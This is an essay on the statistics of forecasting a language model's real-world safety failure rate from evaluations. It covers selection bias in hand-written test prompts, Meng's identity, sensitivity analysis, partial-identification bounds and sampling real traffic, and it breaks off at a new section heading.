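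Suppose the developer uses 200,000 evaluation prompts, chosen in the same way, and a reference sample ten times as large. The standard error falls to about 0.016 points and the interval narrows to between 0.61% and 0.67%, still centred on 0.64%. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a remark that the paradox arises because error bars show only sampling error when they should show total error.

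How misleading an interval is depends on the size of the bias relative to the standard error. Meng gives a formula for the chance that a nominal 95% interval contains the truth, which produces these values:

| Bias, in standard errors | Chance that the interval contains the truth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.1% |

The matched estimate is about eight standard errors from the truth, and would be about 25 standard errors away with the larger samples. A small evaluation has the same bias, but its wide interval is more likely to include the truth.

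### Meng's identity

Meng's work on this problem began when an agency asked him whether to trust a 5% survey sample or administrative records that covered 80% of the population. He wanted to measure how much a large but non-random dataset is worth. His answer applies to any sample from the population of interest, such as chats that a product's users volunteer or turns that staff pick from the logs.

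Take a population of N turns. Let Yⱼ = 1 if the model fails on turn j and Rⱼ = 1 if turn j is in the sample, with both equal to 0 otherwise. If the sample has n turns, the sampling fraction is f = n/N. Here E means the plain average over all N turns, so E(R) = f and E(Y) is the true failure rate. The failure rate in the sample is E(RY)/E(R), and its error is

E(RY)/E(R) − E(Y) = [E(RY) − E(R)E(Y)] / E(R) = Cov(R, Y) / f.

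A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. Since R takes only the values 0 and 1 and averages f, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between inclusion and failure, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, √(p(1 − p)) for a failure rate p. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds exactly for every sample, whether or not anyone drew it at random. It does assume that the recorded outcomes are right, so it leaves out grading mistakes and any setting effect.

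Suppose a company's staff pick 100,000 turns from 100 million, the true failure rate is 0.235%, and the correlation between a turn being picked and failing is 0.001. The sampled fraction f is then 0.001, √((1 − f)/f) is about 31.6, and σ, the standard deviation of failure across all turns, is about 0.0484. The error is 0.001 × 31.6 × 0.0484, or about 0.15 percentage points, which makes the sample's failure rate 0.39%. The nominal standard error, which assumes random sampling, is 0.015 points, so the estimate is ten nominal standard errors too high.

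That multiple follows from the identity, because dividing the error by the standard error for a simple random sample leaves √(N − 1) × ρ, which is 10,000 × 0.001, or 10. The typical size of the correlation in a random sample is 1/√(N − 1), or 0.0001 here, and the staff's choices produced a correlation ten times as large.

Meng also converts the correlation into an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn units that would give the same mean squared error. It is approximately

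n_eff ≈ [f/(1 − f)] × (1/ρ²),

which is about 1,000 in this case. The company has graded 100,000 turns and learned as much about the overall rate as it would have from 1,000 random ones. Because the correlation enters as a square, reducing it by a fifth raises the effective sample size by more than half.

When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.001 can reflect what most people would call a substantial preference for failing turns. The 100 million turns contain 235,000 failures. A random sample of 100,000 would include about 235 of them, and the staff's sample includes about 388, so a failing turn was about 1.65 times as likely as any other to enter the sample. Meng warns that a yes-or-no outcome restricts the values the correlation can take, and the restriction is severe here. If the staff had picked 100,000 turns with no failures, the correlation would have been only −0.0015.

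The size of the population also matters. If traffic grows to 10 billion turns while the correlation stays at 0.001 and the sampling fraction at 0.1%, the sample grows to 10 million and the nominal standard error shrinks tenfold, but the actual error stays at 0.15 points. The estimate is then a hundred nominal standard errors from the truth, and the effective sample size is still about 1,000. Meng calls this the law of large populations.

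The law assumes that the correlation stays the same as the population grows. If the staff kept picking 100,000 turns while traffic grew a hundredfold, and failing turns remained 1.65 times as likely to enter the sample, the correlation would fall to 0.0001. The error would still be 0.15 points, or ten nominal standard errors. When the sample is a tiny part of the traffic, the ratio of inclusion chances is therefore easier to reason about than the correlation. If failures are also rare, the estimated rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by that ratio.

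Weighting changes two of the terms. With weights, the error becomes

ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ.

Here ρ_w is the correlation between failure and the weight each turn receives, with a weight of zero for turns outside the sample. CV is the standard deviation of the sampled turns' weights divided by their average. Unequal weights make the square root larger, so weighting helps only if it reduces the correlation enough to more than offset that increase.

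Suppose the 20,000 prompts in the invented example had come from the product's own logs. Weighting ordinary prompts by 4.5 and sensitive ones by 0.125 would double the square root but cut the correlation by a factor of about 21, so the error would fall about tenfold, from 4.19 points to 0.405. Meng accepts that weighting often reduces error in this way. He objects that weights estimated from a poorly understood selection process have errors of their own, so they are very unlikely to bring the correlation down to the level of a random sample.

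### Prompts that never came from the traffic

The identity does not apply to hand-written prompts, because they were never among the N turns and so have no Rⱼ. An evaluator who uses them is applying a result from one population (the prompts testers write) to another (the prompts users send), which statisticians call transport.

The bias of an exactly matched estimate is then

Σ P(X = x | S = 0) × [P(Y_e = 1 | X = x, S = 1) − P(Y_d = 1 | X = x, S = 0)].

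For each kind of prompt, the formula takes the gap between the failure rates in the evaluation and in real use, then averages these gaps, weighting each by that kind's share of the traffic. In the example, the gap is zero for ordinary prompts and 4.05 points for the sensitive tenth of the traffic, so the bias is 0.405 points.

This formula includes neither the number of prompts nor the volume of traffic, so writing more prompts in the same way does not reduce the error. A company that kept grading turns from its logs would eventually remove the error, because f would reach 1 and the identity would give zero.

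The effective sample size is still meaningful because it compares only mean squared errors. After matching, the 20,000 evaluation prompts give the same mean squared error as about 141 random turns from the traffic. With 200,000 prompts and the larger reference sample, the figure rises to 143. A random sample of 141 turns would be a poor guide to a rate of 0.235%, since it would contain no failures about 72% of the time. But an evaluator who found no failures in such a sample could correctly report that the rate was probably below about 2%, while the interval from 0.54% to 0.74% excludes the true rate.

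### Why the data cannot confirm ignorability

The following two worlds show why an evaluator cannot test for ignorability before deciding whether to use the matched estimate. They differ in how many of the sensitive prompts in the traffic come from people with hostile intent, which nobody records.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive share of traffic | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rate on ordinary evaluation prompts | 0.1% | 0.1% |
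| Failure rate on sensitive evaluation prompts | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Hostile share of sensitive traffic (unrecorded) | 5% | 50% |
| Failure rate on sensitive traffic (unobserved) | 1.45% | 5.5% |
| Deployment failure rate | 0.235% | 0.64% |

World A is the example as described so far. In World B, ignorability holds and the matched estimate is right. The evaluator sees the same covariates, grades and balance after matching in both worlds.

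For samples of given sizes, the distribution of the observed data depends on the covariate distribution in the traffic, P(X | S = 0), the covariate distribution in the evaluation, P(X | S = 1), and the model's failure rate on evaluation prompts with each set of covariates, P(Y_e = 1 | X, S = 1). Ignorability concerns a fourth quantity, P(Y_e = 1 | X, S = 0), the failure rate that traffic prompts would have in the test. Nobody has tested those prompts, so this rate can take any value between 0 and 1 for each x without changing the distribution of the observed data.

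Any test calculated from the data therefore has the same chance of rejecting ignorability in World A as in World B. If the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time in World B, it detects the real problem in World A only 5% of the time. Rejecting at random 5% of the time would work equally well. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the two worlds would produce the same larger dataset.

Recording intent would separate these two worlds, but a critic could then build another pair that differed in another unrecorded feature, such as whether the user had already failed to get an answer from another chatbot. Meng reaches the same conclusion about the correlation between inclusion and outcome in his identity. The sample alone cannot reveal this correlation, because every unit in it has R = 1. If it could, an analyst could use the identity to calculate the error and subtract it.

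### Placebo outcomes and negative controls

An evaluator with additional data can sometimes show that ignorability is false. One way is to use a placebo outcome, which is an outcome other than the failure of interest that has a known rate in the traffic. The evaluator estimates this rate with the same matching and compares the estimate with the known value.

The previous model's refusals could serve this purpose. The evaluator can get that model's refusal rate on real traffic from the company's logs, and can also run the model on the evaluation prompts. Suppose it refused 2% of ordinary prompts, 10% of sensitive prompts without hostile intent and 60% of hostile ones. The refusal rate in the logs would be 3.05%, while matching would estimate 5.3%. Sampling error is only about 0.2 points, too little to explain the gap, so the evaluator would know that the matching had gone wrong.

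The cause could be a feature missing from the covariates or the difference in setting, since the logged refusals happened in real use and the others in a test. The size of the error is also uncertain. Here matching overstates refusals by a factor of 1.7 and the new model's failures by a factor of 2.7, so an evaluator who used the refusal result to correct the failure estimate would still report too high a rate.

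Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the old model had refused based only on topic, turning down 12% of sensitive prompts regardless of the user's intent. The matched and logged refusal rates would then both be 3.0%, and the new model's estimated failure rate would still be 0.64%. A placebo outcome is informative only if it depends on the same unrecorded features as the failure, and the evaluator has to judge whether it does.

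A negative control is a comparison whose true difference should be zero if the assumptions hold. For example, an evaluator could match two evaluation sets to the same traffic. If ignorability holds for both sets, they should give the same failure rate, apart from sampling error. Suppose an outside contractor wrote a second set in which only 20% of the sensitive prompts were hostile. The model would fail on 2.8% of those sensitive prompts, and matching would give a deployment failure rate of 0.37%. The difference between this rate and the first set's 0.64% shows that at least one set violates ignorability, and in this example both do.

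If the contractor had also made half the sensitive prompts hostile, both sets would have produced the same estimate, 0.64%. Professional testers are quite likely to produce this kind of agreement because they tend to share ideas about what makes a good test prompt. A placebo outcome or a negative control can therefore refute ignorability but not confirm it.

### What error bars on evaluations cover

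Most advice on error bars for evaluations is about telling real differences between models from noise, not about selection bias. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for this, and assumes that an evaluation's questions are a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. The standard error then measures how far the score might be from the average over that super-population.

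Miller recommended reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score, and adjusting the standard error when questions come in groups. This adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, a mathematics test with each question in several languages.

Miller also split the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the model's answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the part from the answers. If the questions' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting four answers to each question halves the total variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes only from which questions were randomly drawn.

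The formulas are correct for the population that Miller assumed. When the questions are a random sample of a product's traffic, that population is the traffic. For a hand-written set, the closest equivalent is all the prompts that the same people might have written under the same instructions. The interval from 4.14% to 4.70% around the raw rate in the example is reasonable for those prompts, but it is a mistake to apply it to users. That mistake may be common, since *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass/fail rates and treat the resulting frequencies as calibrated probabilities.

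Miller argues that a model's score usually means little except in comparison with other models' scores. He recommends giving models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which removes noise that comes from some questions being harder for every model. The comparison also removes selection bias if the bias affects both models equally, but it may not.

Suppose a successor to the model in the example fails half as often on hostile prompts (5%), twice as often on ordinary ones (0.2%), and equally often on other sensitive prompts. Its raw evaluation failure rate is 2.44%, against 4.42% for the old model, a difference of about eleven standard errors. Its matched estimate is also lower, at 0.48% against 0.64%. Yet its deployment failure rate is higher, at 0.30% against 0.235%, because ordinary prompts make up most of the traffic.

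Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company advises developers to define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can distinguish real improvements from statistical noise. The company also warns that a model may handle a first message well and respond badly by the fifth. Following this advice would improve the evaluation in the example, but the successor's improvement on the test would still be real and statistically significant, and its users would still see more failures.

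Heng and colleagues widen intervals to allow for uncertainty in the selection probabilities. They warn that the common shortcut, estimating the probabilities and then treating them as known, can make intervals much too narrow. Their method generates many plausible sets of probabilities, calculates an interval from each, and reports the union of the intervals. The union contains the true value if at least one set is close enough to the real probabilities. In their simulations, the method achieved its stated coverage, while existing methods fell well short.

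We can try a rough version of the idea on the example. The reference sample contains 1,000 sensitive prompts out of 10,000, but another draw could easily have contained 940 or 1,060. Recalculating the interval with each of those numbers and joining the results gives a range from about 0.51% to 0.77%. This is somewhat wider than the ordinary interval, but still far from 0.235% because every version of the weights leaves out intent. Heng and colleagues treat hidden bias separately and offer an extension to sensitivity analysis for it.

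| Interval in the example | Range | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, independent prompts | 4.14% to 4.70% | Which prompts the same testers happen to write |
| Raw rate, prompts in groups | 4.03% to 4.81% | The same, when prompts from one template go wrong together |
| Matched rate | 0.54% to 0.74% | Which prompts the testers write and which traffic enters the reference sample |
| Matched rate, union over plausible weights | 0.51% to 0.77% | The same, with more room for error in the weights |
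| Random sample of 20,000 real turns | 0.17% to 0.30% | Which turns the auditor happens to draw |

The last row shows a typical result for an auditor who grades real traffic. Its interval is the only one in the table that contains the true rate.

### The reply from survey practice

Defenders of matching can answer that nearly all survey research would fail this standard. As Jackman and Rivers argued, telephone pollsters do not know their selection probabilities either, because most people decline to answer.

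Meng's analysis supports part of this reply. He compares a random 1% survey in which 60% of people respond with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records are more accurate if their correlation between inclusion and outcome is less than about 26 times the survey's. For a population the size of the American electorate, Meng supposes that non-response has made the survey's correlation five times what chance would produce. The records are then more accurate as long as their correlation is below 0.0068, which is higher than any he found in data from the 2016 presidential election. If the records covered only half the population, the threshold would drop to 0.0034, well within the range he observed, and he would no longer be confident in them. Meng therefore judges non-random data by whether there is enough of it to make up for the likely correlation between inclusion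 and outcome.

By that test, a random sample with some people missing is usually much better than a set of hand-written prompts. Suppose users who withhold their data produce 10% of a chatbot's traffic, and the model fails twice as often on their prompts as on everyone else's. If the failure rate among the remaining users is 0.235%, the true rate over all traffic is 0.2585%, so the sample's estimate is too low by about 0.02 points, one-seventeenth of the error in the matched estimate. The error from missing users scales with their share of the traffic, whereas an estimate from hand-written prompts depends entirely on the assumption.

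The matched interval is therefore harder to defend than the matched estimate. The estimate of 0.64% is much closer to the truth than the raw 4.42%, and anyone who has to choose between them should use it. But the interval suggests that the evaluator has ruled out a rate of 0.235%, and the evaluation provides no grounds for that.

Past errors offer some guide to the size of the bias. Meng points out that the correlation can be calculated once the truth is known, as after an election, and proposes using past values to judge how wrong the next estimate might be. A developer could similarly grade a random sample of an earlier model's traffic and compare the result with the matched estimate made before that model's release. If matching had overstated the earlier model's failure rate by a factor of two or three, the developer would have reason to expect a similar error for the next model, provided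 that testers chose prompts the same way and the new model failed on much the same kinds of prompt.

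## The case for reporting a range: bounds and sensitivity analysis

If past estimates were off by a factor of two or three, the developer could say that the next failure rate probably lies between a third of the matched estimate and three times it. Some statisticians would make a range like this the main result, because they think the evaluation has useful information about deployment but not enough to support a single number.

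Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski has been developing it since the late 1980s. The analyst starts with the data and a few assumptions that most readers would accept, then reports every value of the target that fits both. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, and readers can see how much each one contributes. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) call it misguided to report point estimates that depend on poorly justified assumptions.

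### Traffic with no match

Suppose some traffic has no acceptable match, perhaps because a caliper removed it. Let u be its share of all traffic, r_m the failure rate on the matched traffic and r_u the failure rate on the unmatched traffic. The overall rate is

r = (1 − u) r_m + u r_u.

The evaluation contains nothing like the unmatched traffic, so r_u could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

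(1 − u) r_m ≤ r ≤ (1 − u) r_m + u.

If 5% of traffic has no match and matching gives 0.64% for the rest, the overall rate lies between 0.61% and 5.61%. This range assumes that the 0.64% is correct for the matched traffic, so it doesn't account for possible violations of ignorability.

The width of the range is always u, however rare failures are. Here it is five percentage points, which would be tolerable for a quantity near 50% but is nearly eight times the estimate. Almost all the uncertainty is on the upper side, because the unmatched traffic can lower the rate by only 0.03 points but raise it by almost five. To show that the rate was below 1% without any assumption about the unmatched traffic, an evaluator would have to match more than 99.6% of all traffic.

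Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the same formula to election polls, where people who don't respond take the place of unmatched traffic. In mid-2024 a New York Times/Siena College poll got answers from 1,532 of the more than 113,000 voters it called. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the other 98.6% of voters, Dominitz and Manski's result is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. (Their margin is the largest possible root mean squared error.)

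Modest assumptions narrow the range considerably. If between 30% and 70% of non-respondents support Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If support for him is 0 to 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, the estimate is 49.5% with a margin of 5.1 points. Similarly, if an evaluator assumes that the model fails on at most a tenth of unmatched traffic, the range narrows from 0.61%–5.61% to 0.61%–1.11%.

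Dominitz and Manski also show that weighting respondents by age, race or education does not narrow the range if the pollster knows nothing about non-respondents. The same applies to hand-written evaluation prompts. None of them came from the traffic, so all of the traffic is unobserved, and the range without assumptions is 0% to 100%. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how failure in the evaluation relates to failure in deployment, but that assumption can be much weaker than ignorability.

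### Letting the odds differ by a stated factor

A sensitivity analysis calculates how much an answer changes if an assumption is wrong by a given amount. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, trace the method to a dispute about smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that the predisposition would have to be nine times more common among smokers than among non-smokers to explain the whole association, an implausibly large difference.

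For a deployment failure rate, the natural quantity to vary is the odds of failure, q/(1 − q) for a failure rate q. Let q_e be the failure rate on evaluation prompts with covariates x, and q_d the failure rate in real use on traffic with the same covariates. Ignorability and the absence of a setting effect together make these equal. The weaker assumption is that, for every x, their odds differ by at most a factor θ:

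1/θ ≤ [q_d/(1 − q_d)] / [q_e/(1 − q_e)] ≤ θ.

Solving for q_d gives

q_e / [q_e + θ(1 − q_e)] ≤ q_d ≤ θq_e / [1 − q_e + θq_e].

The evaluator calculates both limits for each kind of prompt and averages them over the traffic. In the invented example, a factor of 4 gives these results:

| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Rate in evaluation | Lowest rate in deployment | Highest rate in deployment |
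|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.40% |
| Sensitive | 10% | 5.5% | 1.43% | 18.9% |
| All traffic | 100% | 0.64% (matched) | 0.17% | 2.25% |

The range for a factor of 4, 0.17% to 2.25%, includes the true rate of 0.235%, unlike all the earlier intervals around the matched estimate. A factor of 2 would have given 0.33% to 1.22%, which misses the true rate, and a factor of 10 would have given 0.07% to 4.57%. The odds of failure on sensitive prompts are 3.96 times as high in the evaluation as in the traffic, so a factor of 4 is only just large enough for those prompts, and a real evaluator would not have known that. The overall range includes the true rate for any factor above about 2.8, because it also allows ordinary prompts to fail less often in deployment than in the test.

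This version compares failure in real use with failure in the test, so it covers a setting effect as well as selection, as long as their combined effect stays within the factor. It does not cover traffic without a match. If 5% of traffic were unmatched and the evaluator assumed nothing about it, the range would be 0.16% to 7.1%.

Sampling error widens the range further. Zhao and colleagues' method for weighted estimates accounts for it by resampling the data many times, recalculating both ends of the range each time, and taking the outer percentiles. By a rough calculation, the range in the example widens only to about 0.14% to 2.6%. Most of the extra width at the top comes from the ordinary prompts, because the evaluation found only four failures among them.

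### Limits on selection

The best-known sensitivity models limit how strongly a hidden feature can affect which prompts are selected, but not how strongly it can affect failure. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced his in 1987 for studies that pair treated people with similar untreated people. His parameter, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which the odds of treatment can differ between two people with the same recorded covariates. In an evaluation, Γ would limit how much a hidden feature can change the odds that a prompt came from the test set rather than the traffic. A value of 1 means that no hidden feature affects selection, and larger values allow for hidden bias.

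Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model, from 2006, extends this idea to weighting. As Zhao and colleagues define it, the odds of selection given both the covariates and the outcome may differ from the odds given the covariates alone by at most a factor Λ (lambda):

1/Λ ≤ odds(S = 1 | X = x, Y = y) / odds(S = 1 | X = x) ≤ Λ.

*Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) points out that the model needs no assumption about how selection depends on the hidden feature, and that survey statisticians have used the same approach.

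These parameters are easy to confuse with θ, and a value that is right for one can be badly wrong for another. In the example, people with hostile intent wrote half of the sensitive evaluation prompts and 5% of the sensitive traffic. A hostile sensitive prompt therefore has 19 times the odds of coming from the evaluation that another sensitive prompt has, so Γ must be at least 19. Its odds are 10 times those of the average sensitive prompt, so Λ must be at least 10 to allow for intent itself. But the odds of failure differ by a factor of only 3.96, because hostile prompts usually don't cause a failure either.

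If there is no setting effect, limiting Γ to 4 also limits the difference in failure odds to a factor of 4, and gives the same range of 0.17% to 2.25%. (Limiting Λ to 4 gives 0.16% to 2.56%.) But limiting the difference in failure odds to a factor of 4 does not limit Γ to 4. The correct Γ in this example is 19, so an evaluator who says that no hidden feature changes the odds of selection by more than a factor of 4 is wrong about how testers choose prompts, even though the range happens to include the true rate. Using a Γ of 19 would widen the range to between 0.04% and 6.9%. Limiting the difference in failure odds directly gives a narrower range because the evaluator has to judge only the combined effect on failure.

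### Choosing the factor

One way to choose θ is to assume that the hidden features matter as much as the strongest recorded covariate. The evaluator leaves out that covariate, repeats the matching and measures how much the odds of failure change. In the example, leaving out the distinction between ordinary and sensitive prompts moves the estimate from 0.64% back to the raw 4.42%, which multiplies the odds by 7.2. A factor of 7.2 gives a range from 0.09% to 3.6%.

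This kind of benchmark can be too small if it is based on a weak measure of the variable that matters most. Suppose the evaluator had also recorded the imperfect flag for hostile wording described earlier, and used it as the benchmark for sensitive prompts. Leaving the flag out changes the estimated odds of failure on these prompts by a factor of 1.6, but even with the flag included, those odds are still 2.5 times too high.

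*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) benchmarks many covariates by leaving out each one in turn and reporting how much it helps explain the outcome, how much it changes the weights, and how strongly those two effects are correlated. For general performance, total device usage was the strongest covariate on both of the first two measures, but the correlation between its two effects was only about 0.10. Few covariates were strong on both measures. An omitted variable causes serious bias only if it affects both selection and the outcome, so a benchmark based on just one of these can be far too pessimistic.

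A developer who has measured the errors of earlier forecasts can use them to set the factor θ. Without such measurements, the evaluator can report the value of θ at which the decision would change, as Cornfield did. If a company will release the model only when its failure rate is below 1%, the example's evidence supports release as long as θ is no more than 1.6. For a limit of 2% the value is 3.5, and for a limit of 5% it is about 11. People who know how the test prompts were written can then argue about whether users' odds of getting a failure could be 3.5 times the testers' odds on similar prompts.

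### Using the direction of the bias

That argument is often easier to make than it sounds, because testers usually look for prompts that cause failures. Manski and Molinari faced a similar problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when most people who got tested had symptoms or had been near someone infected. By 6 April 2020, only 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test. Without assumptions, the range of possible infection rates was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places.

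They then assumed only that the infection rate was at least as high among tested people as among untested people. This gave ranges of 0.1% to 51.7% for Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% for New York and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy. Much of the remaining width came from uncertainty about the tests, because the ranges allowed for the possibility that up to 40% of people who tested negative were infected. In Illinois, this accounted for about 32 percentage points of the 51.7% upper limit. A grader that might miss many failures would raise the upper limit of a deployment failure rate in the same way.

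The equivalent assumption for an evaluation is that, among prompts with the same covariates, the model fails at least as often in the test as in real use. In the example, this caps the rate at 0.64%, and combining it with a factor of 4 gives a range from 0.17% to 0.64%. The whole range is below a 1% limit, and it includes the true rate. But the assumption could be wrong if the developer had trained the model on the failures in the test set, and the upper bound would then be too low.

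### Bounds from non-random school samples

Education researchers have tried these methods on a problem close to the evaluator's, generalising from schools that joined a study to all the schools in a state. SimCalc, a program that teaches rates and proportions with animations, was tested in 92 Texas middle schools. Researchers randomly assigned schools within that sample to use the software, and it raised their pupils' gains by 1.438 standard deviations. But the 92 schools were not a random sample of the state's 1,713. An earlier study that adjusted for 26 covariates estimated the average effect across Texas at 1.452, with a standard error of 0.195.

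Chan (2019), in *An Evaluation of Bounding Approaches for Generalization*, dropped ignorability and let average scores in the other schools lie anywhere in the range observed in the sample. The effect across Texas could then be anything from −4.84 to 4.995. Assuming that participating schools benefited at least as much as the rest would have lowered the upper limit to 1.438 and cut the width of the range by 36%. Dividing the schools into five groups with similar propensity scores narrowed the bounds by up to 38%. Even so, all the ranges included zero, while the adjusted estimate was more than seven standard errors above zero.

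Chan also ran simulations to test how the bounds perform when the assumption about participating schools is wrong. The bounds contained the true effect almost every time when the assumption was plausible, but less than 25% of the time when it held for fewer than 10% of the schools outside the sample. A range can therefore be as misleading as a standard error if the assumption used to narrow it is false.

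Chan (2021), in *The Role of Distributional Overlap on the Precision Gain of Bounds*, studied when grouping schools by propensity score narrows the bounds most. Overlap is the share of the state's schools whose propensity scores fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample's scores. In one set of simulations where the covariates predicted the outcome very well, grouping narrowed the bounds by nearly 70% when overlap was 0.835 and by about 55% when it was 0.691. When overlap was below 0.5, the largest gains were half those at 0.835, and the covariates had to explain at least a quarter of the variation in the outcome for any meaningful gain.

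The study also applied the method to SimCalc and to a trial of a student assessment system in 54 of Indiana's 1,514 elementary and middle schools:

| Study and subject | Overlap | Variation explained by covariates | Bounds before grouping | Bounds after grouping | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, English | 0.54 | 76% | −2.93 to 2.94 | −1.78 to 1.80 | 39% |
| Indiana, mathematics | 0.54 | 63% | −4.20 to 4.21 | −3.03 to 3.05 | 28% |
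| SimCalc, mathematics | 0.74 | 28% | −4.82 to 4.99 | −2.62 to 2.78 | 45% |

SimCalc's bounds narrowed most, although its covariates were much worse at predicting the outcome. Chan attributes the narrowing to SimCalc's greater overlap, and concludes that strong covariates can partly make up for weak overlap.

These gains probably don't carry over to safety failures. If the outcome has the same lowest and highest possible values in every group, the widths of the groups' ranges average to the original width, which is why Dominitz and Manski found that weighting could not narrow the range. The narrowing in the school studies presumably comes from setting tighter limits on the scores within each group. A model either fails or doesn't, so the limits are 0 and 1 for every kind of prompt. Better overlap therefore narrows the worst-case range only by leaving less traffic unmatched.

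### Sensitivity analysis of language-model evaluations

There seems to be no published sensitivity analysis of a language model's deployment safety rate. The closest work is a mathematical paper, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026), on how to predict a model's performance on new text when only older text has labels. The paper distinguishes hidden variables outside the text, such as the writer's characteristics, from those that are in the text but get lost when software converts it into a list of numbers. A user's intent could be of either kind.

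Their method begins with a doubly robust estimate of the model's average error on the new text, then adds an allowance for what the estimate leaves out. The worst case is

adjusted estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The analyst can estimate σ and ν from the data, but has to choose C_Y, C_D and ρ. σ measures how poorly the recorded variables predict the model's errors, and ν grows as the weights become more uneven. C_Y and C_D describe how much the omitted variables would add to the prediction of errors and to the weights, respectively, and ρ describes how strongly those two contributions are correlated.

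Lin and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, using a set of competition problems called MATH as the labelled data. The new text came from MATH-Perturb, which has two altered versions of those problems. One changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other, which is harder, changes the reasoning needed. The adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the harder one. As the researchers increased the assumed strength of the omitted variables, the worst-case figure came to match the model's true performance.

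When Lin and colleagues represented the text with simpler language models, MATH and the harder version overlapped almost perfectly under most of them, even though the problems need different reasoning. An evaluator who matched prompts on such representations could therefore get reassuring overlap and balance but miss the difference that mattered.

When the true performance is known, the analyst can also work backwards to find how strong the omitted variables would have to be to explain the error. This is a formal way to set a factor from past forecasts. In separate experiments on training robust models, the best assumed value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was around 0.8 for a dataset of emotional text and 0.06 for one of hate speech, which suggests that no default value would suit every evaluation.

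Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, deal with hidden selection without using a sensitivity factor. They consider usage logs in which the same user characteristics affect both which model people use and how they judge its output. They prove that a small randomised experiment, together with a simulator that replays candidate models on stored conversations, is enough to identify each model's value. The logs then only reduce the estimation error. However, this approach requires the company to run the experiment.

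### Are the ranges too wide, and is the factor arbitrary?

Critics say that a range from 0.17% to 2.25% is useless to someone deciding whether to release a model, and Chan concedes that bounds are often too wide to be informative. Manski and Molinari reply that, with the data given, only stronger assumptions can narrow the range, and they invite readers who can defend such assumptions to add them. A wide range can still settle a decision. The whole range in the example is below 5%, which is enough for a company with a 5% limit, but a company with a 1% limit could not decide from this evaluation without a further assumption.

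A range also shows which evidence is worth improving. When 5% of traffic has no match, writing more test prompts of the usual kinds does not narrow the five-point range. If the evaluator instead ran the model on 300 random prompts from the unmatched traffic and found no failures, the failure rate there would probably be below 1%, and the upper limit would fall from 5.61% to about 0.66%.

The more serious complaint, that the factor is a judgement, is correct. An evaluator can pick a small factor to get a reassuring result or a large one to block a release. Choosing the factor before seeing the results and publishing the range for several values make this harder, but they don't make any particular value right. The range also comes without probabilities for the values inside it, so a reader can't tell whether 0.2% is more likely than 2%.

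But the matched estimate depends on a judgement too. Reporting 0.64% with only a standard error amounts to choosing a factor of exactly 1, which almost nobody would defend for prompts that testers picked because they looked difficult. In the example, a factor of 3, 4 or 10 would have given a range that included the true rate, but a factor of 1 would not.

Manski and Molinari preferred to narrow their ranges with better data, above all from random testing of the population, rather than with better assumptions.

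## The case for sampling real traffic instead

To test on real traffic, an evaluator draws turns at random from the product's logs, runs the model on them and grades the responses. If every turn is equally likely to be drawn, the share of failures in the sample estimates the deployment failure rate directly. The evaluator needs no covariates or ignorability assumption, because random selection doesn't depend on whether the model fails. In the invented example, the matched interval missed the true rate, but an interval from 20,000 random turns would usually contain it.

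A new model has no traffic before its release, which is when the developer most needs the rate. Williams and colleagues instead use the previous model's traffic, a method they call deployment simulation.

### How deployment simulation works

The evaluator draws user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each sampled turn, the new model is given the conversation up to and including that turn, and it writes the next response. If the sampled turn is the third question in a chat about a tax return, the new model receives the first two questions, the current model's answers to them, and the third question.

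Next, an automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. The evaluator adds any important ones to the list, then writes grading instructions for every kind and freezes them. The forecast is the share of responses that the grader marks as failures.

After the release, the evaluator runs the same graders on a random sample of the new model's real traffic and compares the measured rate with the forecast. A developer that does this after every release will find out how wrong its forecasts tend to be.

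### How accurate the forecasts were

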